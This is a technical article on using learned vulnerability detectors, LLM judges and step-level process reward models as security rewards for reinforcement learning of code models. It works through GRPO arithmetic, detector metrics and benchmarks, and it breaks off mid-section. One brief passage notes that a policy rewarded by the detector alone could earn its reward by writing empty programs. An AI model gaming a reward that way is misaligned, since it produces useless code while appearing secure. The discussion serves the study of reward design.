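# Learned vulnerability detectors and language-model judges as rewards for secure code generation

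## Security rewards and the two kinds of learned grader

Language models often write code that works but is open to attack. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 119 small programming tasks, each with separate tests for function and security. Among the newest flagship models of seven families, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. One way to reduce that share is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, a scorer rates each one for security, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the results depend heavily on the scorer.

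Take a prompt that asks for a function to look up a customer by name. One answer builds the database query by gluing the name into a string of SQL, the language in which programs address databases:

`"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

Another answer sends the query and the name separately, as a parameterised query:

`execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))`

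Both return the right row for "Alice". If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the condition in the concatenated query is true for every row, so the function returns the whole table. The parameterised query searches for a customer with that exact name and returns no rows. The weakness is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types.

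An ordinary functional test gives both answers the same mark, so the security score has to come from somewhere else. A static analyser, which checks code against fixed rules without running it, might have a rule against concatenating input into queries. A test harness could run both answers with the attack as input. Or a neural network could grade the code as text, without applying fixed rules or running it. Researchers disagree about whether such a grade is good enough to train on.

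### From scores to a changed model

The code-writing model in training is the policy, each program it writes in answer to a training prompt is a rollout, and the number a rollout gets for how secure it appears is the security reward. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a prompt, such as the customer lookup.
2. Let the policy write several rollouts for it. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ.
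3. Score every rollout.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that the better-scoring rollouts become more probable and the worse-scoring ones less.

The next round starts from the adjusted policy, which means the scorer keeps meeting code that its own earlier scores helped to shape.

A common recipe for the fourth step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The older standard method, PPO, needs a second network, typically of a size comparable to the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The advantage of rollout i, the number that decides how hard the update pushes and in which direction, is

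Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes four rollouts for the customer lookup and only the first is parameterised. The scorer gives 1 to code it accepts as secure and 0 to code it flags, and it judges all four correctly, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean (0.25) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.433) gives advantages of +1.73 for the parameterised query and −0.58 for each of the other three. The update makes every token of the first rollout somewhat more likely and every token of the others somewhat less likely. Clipping limits how much a single update gains from moving the policy, and a penalty keeps the policy near a reference model.

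If the scorer also mistakenly accepts the second rollout, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages become +1, +1, −1, −1. The update then reinforces the injectable query as strongly as the safe one, and it reinforces the safe one less than before.

Only score differences within a group affect the advantages. If security is the whole reward, raising the reward from 1 to 2 changes nothing, and a group in which every rollout gets the same score provides no learning signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a single accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +7.9. If the scorer accepted it by mistake, that advantage goes to a vulnerable program. The textbook mentions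 a proposal to drop the division, though this would give less weight to prompts where only a few rollouts succeed.

### What the graders take in and give back

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) object to using static analysers as scorers because each covers a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, and the best are too slow for thousands of rollouts per training step. Many analysers also need code that compiles, and a single generated function often does not compile.

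A learned detector is a neural model trained on labelled code to classify code as vulnerable or not. The simplest kind receives only the code of one function and returns a number between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a label. *Enhancing Code Vulnerability Detection via Vulnerability-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2024) uses five such classifiers, one for each of five CWEs. Each marks a function as vulnerable when its output exceeds 0.5, and a majority vote then combines their labels. Other detectors receive more input and return more output. The reward model in SecCoderX, the system of Wu and colleagues, receives the code together with the CWE to look for, and returns written reasoning followed by a binary label. Checking for one named CWE is easier than searching for any fault, though a rollout may contain a different fault.

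An LLM judge is a general language model prompted or lightly tuned to grade the security of code. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such judges in software engineering, defines them by their inputs and outputs. The inputs are the item to grade, the criteria, the type of evaluation (one item alone, a comparison of two, or a ranking of several) and, if there is one, a reference solution. The output is a grade, a ranking or a choice, optionally with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For the customer lookup, the prompt might contain the task description, the rollout and an instruction to give a security grade from 0 to 5. The task description can matter a good deal, because it may be the only text that indicates a value comes from a user. Using LLM judges for code is much better established than using them for security. Of the 42 studies the survey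 had collected by August 2025, 27 graded generated code, and its taxonomy lists only one under vulnerability explanations.

The two kinds of grader differ in where they get their notion of a vulnerability, not in their architecture. A learned detector gets it from datasets of labelled functions, so SecCoderX's reward model counts as one even though it is a language model with eight billion parameters. A judge relies on what its general training taught it about security and on the criteria in its prompt. Detectors therefore tend to be vulnerable to poor labels, while judges tend to be vulnerable to gaps in their knowledge and poorly worded prompts.

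Under GRPO, it matters whether the detector's output is used as a label or as a probability. Suppose a detector assigns the parameterised query a 0.7 probability of being vulnerable and each of the three glued ones 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5 it labels all four vulnerable, so every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing. If the reward is instead one minus the probability, the four rewards are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and normalisation gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as a perfect scorer would. But normalisation magnifies noise just as readily. If four equally vulnerable rollouts receive rewards of 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, and the policy is trained on a meaningless difference.

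### Measuring a scorer's accuracy

By convention, which *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) sets out for single functions, a "positive" is a verdict of "vulnerable". This takes some getting used to in a reward setting, since the reward goes to the negatives. Suppose a detector labels 100 vulnerable and 100 secure functions as follows:

| | Flagged as vulnerable | Accepted as secure |
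|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable functions | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) |
| 100 secure functions | 20 (false positives) | 80 (true negatives) |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of vulnerable code that the detector flags, here 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of secure code that it flags, here 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 60 out of 80, or 75%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 140 out of 200, or 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and detection rate R, 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 66.7%.

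A detector that calls every function vulnerable would have the same F1 as this one. It would detect 100% of the vulnerable functions with a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. *AEGIS* (2026) gives the same warning about a widely used test set of 435 vulnerable and 435 patched functions, on which flagging everything results in an F1 of 0.67 with a false alarm rate of 100%. Such a detector is useless as a filter for a human reviewer, and it would give all code the same reward. A detector with an F1 in the sixties on a balanced set could therefore be a fairly useful scorer or provide no signal at all.

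The reward gap, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, is a better measure for training. If accepted code gets a reward of 1 and flagged code gets 0, the detector in the table gives secure functions an average reward of 0.8 and vulnerable ones 0.4, so its reward gap is 0.4. The detector that flags everything has a gap of zero.

The reward gap also does not depend on how common vulnerable code is, whereas precision, accuracy and F1 all do. When 3 in every 100 functions are vulnerable, the detector in the table still has a gap of 0.4, but its precision drops to about 8%. A detector that never flags anything would be 97% accurate on the same functions. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, reject both accuracy and F1 for practical use for similar reasons. They propose capping the false alarm rate at a low level, such as 0.5%,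 and reporting how many vulnerabilities the detector misses. That suits a tool that scans large amounts of mostly sound code. Training a policy is different because the proportion of vulnerable rollouts depends on the prompts and should fall as training goes on.

Ding and colleagues also introduced the pairwise test, as part of their PrimeVul dataset. Each test item is a vulnerable function together with its patched version, and the detector must flag the one and clear the other. There are four possible outcomes:

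- pair-correct: it flags the vulnerable function and clears the patch;
- both flagged;
- both cleared;
- reversed: it clears the vulnerable function and flags the patch.

A coin toss for each function gets 25% of pairs right, and flagging everything gets none.

On such pairs, the reward gap equals the pair-correct rate minus the reversed rate, because pairs with the same verdict on both functions add equally to detections and false alarms and cancel out. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) call this difference the "net score" in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. Their results show that F1 can be very misleading. On 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 (67.2%) of the seven models they queried through commercial interfaces, but it flagged both functions in 82% of pairs. It got 11.1% of pairs right and reversed 1.9%, a reward gap of 0.09. Across 42 combinations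 of model and benchmark, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions (+0.86) and hardly at all with pair-correctness (+0.16).

The pairwise test is closer than the other measures to how GRPO uses a scorer, because rollouts for one prompt share most of their text, as a function and its patch do. The safe and unsafe customer lookups, for example, differ in a single line. The test is stricter in one respect, since the scorer must label each function correctly, whereas a graded reward only needs to rank the secure rollout above the vulnerable one. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that ranking is the easier task.

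### Two benchmarks, two meanings of "secure"

Studies of security rewards commonly report results on CyberSecEval and CWEval, and the two do not measure the same thing.

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark from Meta built around a static analyser, the Insecure Code Detector, which covers 189 patterns from 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. The team ran the analyser over open-source code and turned each insecure practice it found into a prompt. In the autocomplete version, the model continues from the ten lines before the insecure one. In the instruct version, it receives a plain-English request that a language model wrote from the surrounding code. The same analyser then checks the answer and counts it as secure if no rule matches. The score is the share of prompts with secure answers.

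Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 completions per language by hand and found that the analyser had a precision of 96% and detected 79% of the insecure completions. The models in their study produced flagged code 30% of the time on average; if the hand-labelled sample was representative, the true rate of insecure code was nearer 36%. A more serious problem is that the benchmark doesn't test whether the code works, so an empty answer counts as secure. Wu and colleagues addressed this by having Gemini-2.5-Flash grade each answer for function from 0 to 5, which makes the evaluation itself depend on an LLM judge. The analyser is also unreliable on fragments of code. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *CWEval* that it flagged only 562 of the 1,916 vulnerable samples that come with the benchmark.

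CWEval runs the code. Its 119 tasks, the same ones Santos de Moura and colleagues used, cover 31 CWEs in five languages, and its prompts never mention security. It counts a program as secure if the program behaves safely under attack. Depending on the weakness, the test imposes a time limit, checks for illegal memory access, or checks whether the data survived an attempted SQL injection. Each task comes with one reference solution that passes every test and at least one that works but fails on security. Together they prove that the vulnerability exists and that a programmer can fix it without losing function.

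The benchmark yields two scores. Func@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts works, and func-sec@k is the chance that at least one both works and is secure. If c of the n programs sampled for a task meet a score's criterion, the estimate of that score for the task is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When k = 1, this equals c/n.

Scoring security and function on the same program can reveal losses that separate benchmarks miss. SafeCoder, an earlier fine-tuning method, seemed to make CodeLlama-7B safer without reducing function when its developers measured the two on separate benchmarks. On CWEval, which scores them together, Peng and colleagues found that SafeCoder lowered func@1 from 30.8% to 15.4% and func-sec@1 from 13.8% to 7.4%. The share of working programs that were also secure rose only slightly, from 45% to 48%.

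CWEval can also pass a vulnerable program, because each security test checks only for the weakness its task was built around and uses only inputs that someone thought of. The benchmark is small, so if a study samples one program per task, a gain of five percentage points is a difference of six programs.

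## The case for a trained vulnerability detector as the reward

Researchers have built large datasets for training vulnerability detectors from the public records of security fixes in open-source projects. A typical entry holds a CWE label and the code of a function before and after the fix. Datasets of coding tasks with secure answers are far scarcer, and Wu and colleagues built SecCoderX to make up for that scarcity with detection data. The entries don't include coding requests, so they can't train a policy directly, but they can train a detector that scores answers to any request.

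Much of the argument is about scale. SecCoderX trains on about 24,000 prompts for five epochs, with ten rollouts per prompt, so about 1.2 million programs need scores. Writing good tests for 24,000 tasks would take a great deal of work. Like static analysers, a learned detector needs no tests, but it also isn't limited to fixed rules or to code that compiles. On four detection benchmarks, Wu and colleagues found static analysers slower and less accurate than their model at comparable computing budgets.

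A score also lets the policy learn from its own code. SafeCoder fine-tunes on a fixed set of secure examples, and ProSec, another earlier method, fine-tunes on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, so both train the policy to imitate code it might never have written. Under reinforcement learning, the policy only has to write a safe version some of the time, and the reward makes that version more common. Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that code models already have the knowledge needed to write secure code, and that a suitable reward is enough to make them use it.

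### Prompts that invite a weakness

The training prompts must often lead the policy to write vulnerable code, because GRPO gets no security signal from ten rollouts that are all secure. SecCoderX derives the prompts from vulnerable functions in PrimeVul and in R2Vul, another detection dataset. For each function, Gemini-2.5-Pro generates several software projects that might need similar code. It generates ten per function for CWEs with fewer than 1,000 vulnerable examples and five for the others. SecCoderX then samples up to 1,000 of these scenarios per CWE and randomly assigns each one C, C++, Java, JavaScript or Python. A language model writes a coding task for each scenario, with instructions to make the task likely to lead a developer into the given weakness by accident, without hinting at the weakness or asking for unsafe code. This produces about 24,000 prompts covering 24 CWEs.

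One seed is a C function that reads a default directory from a configuration file. Its label is CWE-59, in which a program follows a file-system link to a place it should not touch. The pipeline turned this function into a Python task, which is to take a path from a user's configuration, check that it stays inside a workspace, and create a folder there for build output. The task description includes a warning about `../` "or other tricks" but doesn't mention links. A program that only normalizes the path text would catch `../` but would still write outside the workspace if a folder on the path were a link leading outside it.

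Each prompt keeps the label of the CWE it was written to provoke, and the reward model checks for that CWE. A prompt written to provoke SQL injection, such as the customer lookup, would be labeled CWE-89, so the reward model could focus on the line that builds the query.

### Training the reward model

The reward model started as Qwen3-8B, an open general-purpose model. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 37,000 labelled functions covering 144 CWEs and nine programming languages. Each function came with an analysis written by GPT-4.1 in three steps: what the code does, which weaknesses it could plausibly have, and whether each one is present. They then trained the model with GRPO on R2Vul, whose labels cover 265 CWEs, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the dataset label and 0 when it didn't. SecCoderX then uses GRPO again to train the policy against this reward model.

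The original Qwen3-8B had an average F1 of 57.7% over four detection benchmarks. Fine-tuning on labels alone lowered this to 53.8%, while including the written analyses raised it to 62.6%, which supports the view that the reasoning matters. GRPO then raised it to 67.9%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3%. Part of this last gain came from flagging more code, since the detection rate rose from 62.9% to 81.2% while precision fell from 64.3% to 59.4%. On PrimeVul's test set, the final F1 was 62.0%, lower than a detector would get by flagging everything.

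Naming the CWE seems to help. Average F1 was 3.9 points lower without it, but the precision, recall and F1 reported for that variant are identical on two benchmarks, SVEN and R2Vul, which is almost certainly a copying error. Excluding R2Vul, the gain from naming the CWE is 3.2 points. The reward model's prompt names one CWE but also covers any other vulnerability. Because the model gives a single verdict on the whole program, a rollout can lose its reward over an unrelated weakness, even if that weakness doesn't exist.

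GRPO rewarded only the verdict, so that stage did not check the reasoning. Wu and colleagues present one example in full, a vulnerable TensorFlow function that the original Qwen3-8B labels safe and the trained model correctly flags. The trained model's explanation is that the function writes to a table of counts before it checks the batch number. The printed code does the check first, but it rejects only batch numbers that are too large, not negative ones, and the explanation omits this flaw. The policy would have received the right reward here, but a grader that reaches correct labels by faulty reasoning may mislabel unfamiliar code.

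### The reward formula

A policy that earned its reward from the detector alone could write empty programs, which contain no vulnerabilities. SecCoderX runs no tests during training, so it uses resemblance to an earlier answer as a stand-in for working code. Before training starts, the policy writes one reference program for each prompt. The reward for a rollout is

r = r_format + r_vul + r_length + r_vul × r_length × (1 + r_tree)

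where

- r_format is 1 if the code stands between triple backticks, and 0 otherwise;
- r_vul is 2 if the reward model accepts the code as secure, and 0 if it flags it;
- r_length is 1 if the rollout has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the reference, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits;
- r_tree, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the reference's syntax tree reappears in the rollout. The syntax tree is the nested structure of statements and expressions that a parser finds in code, and the comparison ignores names.

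A correctly formatted rollout of normal length, with a secure verdict and a tree similarity of 0.8, scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. If the reward model flags it, both terms that contain r_vul vanish and the score is 2. Other cases work out as follows:

| Correctly formatted rollout | Judged secure | Judged vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Normal length, similarity 0.8 | 7.6 | 2 |
| 40% shorter, similarity 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
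| 60% longer, similarity 0.8 | −6.2 | −1 |
| Empty, similarity 0 | −3 | −1 |

The formula blocks the empty program, but it also has side effects that its designers probably did not intend. When the length term is negative, greater similarity to the reference lowers the score. For example, a secure rollout that is 40% shorter than the reference scores 1.5 with a similarity of 0 but only 0.7 with a similarity of 0.8. Outside the length limits, a secure verdict also lowers the score. A program 60% longer than its reference scores −6.2 if the reward model classifies it as secure and −1 if the model flags it.

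This can penalise real fixes. Wu and colleagues kept every prompt whose reference had at least five lines, and a fix that adds four lines of input checks to a six-line program makes it 67% longer. Suppose a group contains one secure rollout of normal length (7.6), two vulnerable ones (2 each) and one secure but overlong one (−6.2). GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.27, +0.13, +0.13 and −1.53. The update slightly reinforces both vulnerable programs, and its largest effect is to discourage the overlong secure one.

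The reference may itself be vulnerable or broken. The untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passes only about 60% of the unit tests on CWEval, so the similarity term will often reward code that repeats the reference's mistakes.

### Results on three models

Wu and colleagues trained three open models this way and tested each by having it generate one program per prompt. The safety rate is the share of prompts for which the benchmark's own checker accepts the program as secure. The function score is the share of unit tests passed for CWEval and a grade from Gemini-2.5-Flash for CyberSecEval. The effective safety rate is the average function score with insecure programs counted as zero. The table gives each measure before and after training, in per cent.

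| Model | Benchmark | Safety rate | Function score | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | CyberSecEval | 64.5 → 73.6 | 36.3 → 38.6 | 21.0 → 25.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | CWEval | 23.5 → 24.4 | 42.5 → 44.9 | 19.0 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | CyberSecEval | 62.4 → 68.7 | 45.6 → 45.5 | 26.5 → 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | CWEval | 32.8 → 42.0 | 59.1 → 56.5 | 30.4 → 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CyberSecEval | 61.5 → 69.4 | 54.3 → 56.5 | 32.0 → 37.3 |
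| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CWEval | 33.6 → 38.7 | 60.2 → 56.1 | 32.9 → 34.3 |

The headline improvement of about 10% in effective safety rate is relative. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average over the two benchmarks rose from 32.45% to 35.82%, a gain of 3.4 percentage points, or 10.4% of the starting value. The relative gains for CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B were 9.9% and 12.2%.

The older methods did much worse by this measure. SafeCoder and ProSec reduced the 7B Qwen model's average effective safety rate to 20.2% and 20.5%, largely because they damaged its ability to write working code. The ProSec figure may be unfairly low, since Wu and colleagues had to reproduce the method with data originally made for CodeLlama. SecCoderX raised the 7B model's first-attempt scores on two standard sets of general programming problems, from 79.9% to 82.7% on HumanEval+ and from 65.0% to 67.5% on MBPP+. Model size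 still mattered more than security training, since Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had an average effective safety rate of 41.8% without any security training from this project.

Converted to counts out of CWEval's 119 tasks, the safety rates rose from 28 to 29 secure programs for CodeLlama-7B, from 39 to 50 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 40 to 46 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Some of the additional secure programs did not fully work. For the 7B Qwen model, the effective safety rate is equivalent to 39.2 secure, fully working programs before training and 40.8 after, a gain of only 1.6 from six more secure programs. For CodeLlama-7B, the effective rate fell. The claim that SecCoderX preserves function therefore holds on the general coding problems but not for the two Qwen models on CWEval, the only security benchmark here that tests function by running the code.

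The safety gains on CyberSecEval are more consistent, between 6 and 9 points for each model, and the static analyser that measured them played no part in training. This is good evidence that what the policies learned carries over to a different checker, though some of the improvements may be modest. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to append a slash to a string in C. The untrained model allocates a buffer of exactly the right size and fills it with `strcpy` and `strcat`, which do not check the buffer's size. The trained model specifies how many bytes to copy. Wu and colleagues classify the untrained model's code as a buffer overflow because something else might lengthen the string after it is measured and before it is copied. In ordinary use that code never overflows, so the change is closer to good practice than to fixing an exploitable bug.

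The function scores on CyberSecEval are less certain than the safety rates. Wu and colleagues defend Gemini-2.5-Flash as a judge because it ranks the methods similarly to CWEval's unit tests. They also checked 50 programs manually and found it right in "the vast majority of cases", but they give no exact figure. However, in one comparison of five models, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave its own programs the highest score on CyberSecEval, 95%, while its programs had the lowest pass rate on CWEval's unit tests, 35%.

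### What the ablations can establish

To find out which parts of the reward matter, Wu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B several times, leaving out one term each time.

| Reward used in training | CyberSecEval safety rate | CWEval tasks secure (of 119) | Average effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.5% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Full reward | 69.4% | 46 | 35.8% |
| Without the vulnerability term | 60.0% | 43 | 33.2% |
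| Without the length term | 63.0% | 40 | 33.5% |
| Without tree similarity | 70.8% | 49 | 36.4% |
| Without the format term | 69.7% | 49 | 36.4% |

On CyberSecEval, the whole gain depends on the detector. Without the detector's verdict in the reward, the safety rate ended slightly below that of the untrained model. A gap of more than nine points on such a large set of prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, and this is the strongest single result for using a trained detector as a reward.

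The gain of six tasks on CWEval is encouraging but much less conclusive, because half of it appeared without any security reward. In the formula, tree similarity is multiplied by the verdict, so deleting the verdict would leave only formatting and normal length to reward. The policy trained that way still wrote three more secure programs than the untrained model. Removing the format term also changed the score by three tasks, though it should hardly matter for models that already format their answers correctly. Shifts of this size look like ordinary variation between training runs, but Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs from which to estimate that variation.

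Even the effective safety rate was slightly higher without tree similarity, or without the format term, than with the full reward. Tree similarity did protect function, since the average function score dropped by 5.6 points without it. The length limits mattered for security almost as much as the detector's verdict did. Wu and colleagues suggest that these limits keep the search close to the policy's old answers, which a small patch can often make safe.

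None of these runs replaced the trained detector with another scorer, such as a static analyser, the original Qwen3-8B or GPT-4.1. The results therefore support using some kind of security reward, but they don't show whether a trained detector is the best source for it. The nearest comparison is with PurpCode-14B, which Wu and colleagues describe as trained with rule-based feedback. It had a higher safety rate on CyberSecEval (76.5%) and a lower average effective safety rate (32.0%) than the 7B model from SecCoderX, but it also differs in size and training data. The ablations of the reward model measured only how well it detected vulnerabilities, so they don't show how the written analyses, the grader's GRPO stage or the CWE label affected the policy.

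### Other systems with learned security rewards

Few systems closely resemble SecCoderX, and some that are similar get their security signal from a different source. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) combine an LLM judge with a trained reward model. The judge, a prompted 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model, reads each rollout and lists the tokens that belong to secure code, such as a bounds check. Each listed token earns a bonus of 0.2. If the judge finds a vulnerability, it also sets a penalty, which the system spreads evenly over all the tokens in the program. The trained reward model adds a separate score, but Quan and colleagues do not say what data they trained it on.

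Their ablations test the reward model with and without the judge. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a func-sec@1 of 32.7% on the C and C++ tasks in CWEval. Reinforcement learning with the trained reward model alone lowered this to 30.8%, and adding the judge's token rewards raised it to 38.5%. These scores are consistent with 17, 16 and 20 successes on a set of 52 tasks. The scores on CyberSecEval followed the same pattern, at 68.8%, 66.8% and 74.8%, so the improvement came from the judge. This is only weak evidence against trained detectors in general, because the reward model's training data is undisclosed and the model may have been a poor one.

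Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation*, used GRPO to train SmartCoder-R1 to write smart contracts, programs that manage assets on a blockchain. A rollout earns 0.3 for compiling, 0.5 for passing a security check and 0.2 for the right format. The security check consists of regular expressions and static analysis scripts, which Yu and colleagues deliberately made strict, accepting some false alarms to miss fewer vulnerabilities. None of the reward comes from a learned scorer, so the results are evidence for rules as a reward. *JevVibe* (2026) does use a learned classifier, but its CWE predictions guide the repair of existing code.

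The closest parallel is a comparison in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* by Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), who favour evidence from running the code. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B with GRPO on scores from SecCodePRM, a process reward model that scores the security of each step of an answer instead of only the finished program. Their own reward, based on what happens when the program is run under attack, produced better results on held-out tests at both model sizes. Averaging the two rewards worked better than either alone, so the learned score added something that the attacks had missed.

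## The case for scoring code step by step while it is written

A verdict on a finished program doesn't identify the lines responsible for it. If a 40-line answer to the customer lookup contains one concatenated query, GRPO gives all 40 lines the same negative advantage, although 39 of them may be fine. The good lines also appear in secure rollouts, so their probability can recover, but this takes many samples. Quan and colleagues describe the problem as dilution, because when only a few tokens in a long program matter for security, they make up a negligible part of the training signal. The verdict also comes too late to improve the program it grades, whereas scoring every few lines could catch the concatenated query before the model builds on it.

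Process reward models can score code step by step while it is written. *SecCodePRM* (2026) presents one for code security that can score unfinished code as well as whole programs.

### Step labels from patches

Labeling each step in mathematics takes a lot of human work or computation. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues point out in *Stop Summation* (2025) that researchers have either had people mark every step or estimated each step's value from many sampled continuations. Security fixes are an easier source of labels, because a patch records which lines its author changed.

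SecCodePRM splits programs into steps of a few lines each, averaging about 55 tokens in the SVEN dataset, and labels the steps by comparing the vulnerable version of the code with the patched one. Steps that the patch changed are labelled vulnerable, and the rest secure. Static analysers and expert annotations also contributed to the labels. In SVEN's vulnerable functions, about 24% of steps are labelled vulnerable, compared with about 13% in PreciseBugs, a collection of bug fixes with much longer programs.

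The scorer is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with an added classification layer that chooses between "secure" and "vulnerable". The score of step t is the margin between the two probabilities, given all the code up to that step:

r_t = P(secure) − P(vulnerable)

It ranges from −1 to 1. A weighted sum turns the step scores into one score for the program:

R = Σ w_t r_t, where w_t = exp(−r_t / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

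The minus sign gives the riskiest steps the most weight. The temperature T controls how much more they count, and as T approaches 0, R approaches the lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues use the same weighting for steps of mathematical reasoning.

Suppose the vulnerable customer lookup has five steps, and the scorer objects only to the third. With T = 1, the calculation is as follows:

| Step | Score r_t | Weight w_t | Contribution |
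|---|---|---|---|
| Define the function | 0.9 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Open the database | 0.9 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Glue the name into the query | −0.8 | 0.578 | −0.462 |
| Run the query | 0.9 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Return the rows | 0.9 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Whole program | | 1 | −0.08 |

A plain average would be 0.56, which looks fairly safe. At T = 0.1, almost all the weight falls on the third step, so R is −0.80. The temperature matters more in long programs. With 99 steps scored 0.9 and one scored −0.8, R is 0.81 at T = 1 but still −0.80 at T = 0.1.

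### Choosing among candidate programs

SecCodePRM is meant to rank several continuations proposed by a code model, which then continues from the best one. In the experiments, however, the code model wrote complete programs, 10 per prompt for SVEN and 20 for CWEval, and SecCodePRM picked from those. The experiments therefore tested step scores for grading finished programs, not whether intervening early helps.

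SecCodePRM also presents its scores as a dense reward signal, one that gives feedback at every step, but it uses no reinforcement learning and leaves the code models' weights unchanged. Le and colleagues later trained policies on the scores.

On CWEval, SecCodePRM was compared with a general process reward model from the Qwen family and with a baseline that had no reward model. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of working programs that were also secure.

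| Code model | Program chosen by | func@1 | func-sec@1 | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Baseline | 56.81% | 32.65% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | General reward model | 57.14% | 38.66% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SecCodePRM | 59.66% | 42.86% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Baseline | 67.06% | 41.64% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | General reward model | 73.11% | 47.90% | 66% |
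| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SecCodePRM | 78.15% | 54.62% | 70% |

The headline gains of 11.09 points in func@1 and 12.98 in func-sec@1 (which the paper also calls safe@1) are for the larger model. The baseline may be weaker than the ranking by probability that the paper describes. One baseline score, 56.81% of 119 tasks, equals 67.6 programs, but choosing one program per task would give a whole number. All four baseline figures match an average over all 20 candidates, which is the expected result of choosing at random.

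Much of the gain doesn't depend on security training. The general reward model alone improved func-sec@1 by about 6 points for both code models, which is 59% of SecCodePRM's gain for the smaller model and 48% for the larger. This fits *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that process reward models trained on mathematics do about as well on code as those trained for code. For the 30B model, about half of SecCodePRM's gain came from choosing more programs that worked. If the share of working programs that were secure had stayed at 62%, func-sec@1 would still have risen to 48.5%.

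SecCodePRM's lead over the general reward model is five more working, secure programs out of 119 for the 7B model and eight more for the 30B model. Some of this lead probably reflects security, because SecCodePRM was not consistently better at choosing correct programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, its first choice was correct 41.49% of the time, compared with 43.44% for the general model and 40.51% for the baseline. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, SecCodePRM scored 55.19% and the general model 53.23%, which was no better than the baseline.

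SecCodePRM's lead over the general reward model also shrinks when the user gets more than one suggestion. With the 7B model and five suggestions per CWEval task, the general reward model was ahead, 51.26% to 49.58%. On SVEN, random choice gave secure code about 75% of the time. SecCodePRM did clearly better than both random choice and the general model when it chose one program, but the two reward models were about level at three programs, and the general one was slightly ahead at five. Ranking makes less difference when the user gets half of the ten candidates.

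SVEN's generation test is weaker evidence than CWEval because it relies on the static analyser CodeQL. Peng and colleagues describe a CodeQL rule for unsafe URL checks that caught two vulnerable programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. Static analysers also helped label SecCodePRM's training data, so SecCodePRM and SVEN's test may make some of the same errors.

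An appendix to *SecCodePRM* compares several ways of combining step scores on SVEN. Several rules, including one that takes the lowest step score, chose a secure program 85% of the time, compared with 92% for a perfect choice. The weighted average did so only 62% of the time, below the comparison's 71% baseline. The appendix prints the weights without the minus sign, which gives the safest steps the most influence and would change the vulnerable customer lookup's score from −0.08 to 0.83. If the experiment used the formula as printed, that may explain the poor result.

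### How accurate the scores are

Ranking can work with inaccurate scores, but a warning in an editor or a reward for an individual step needs each score to be accurate.

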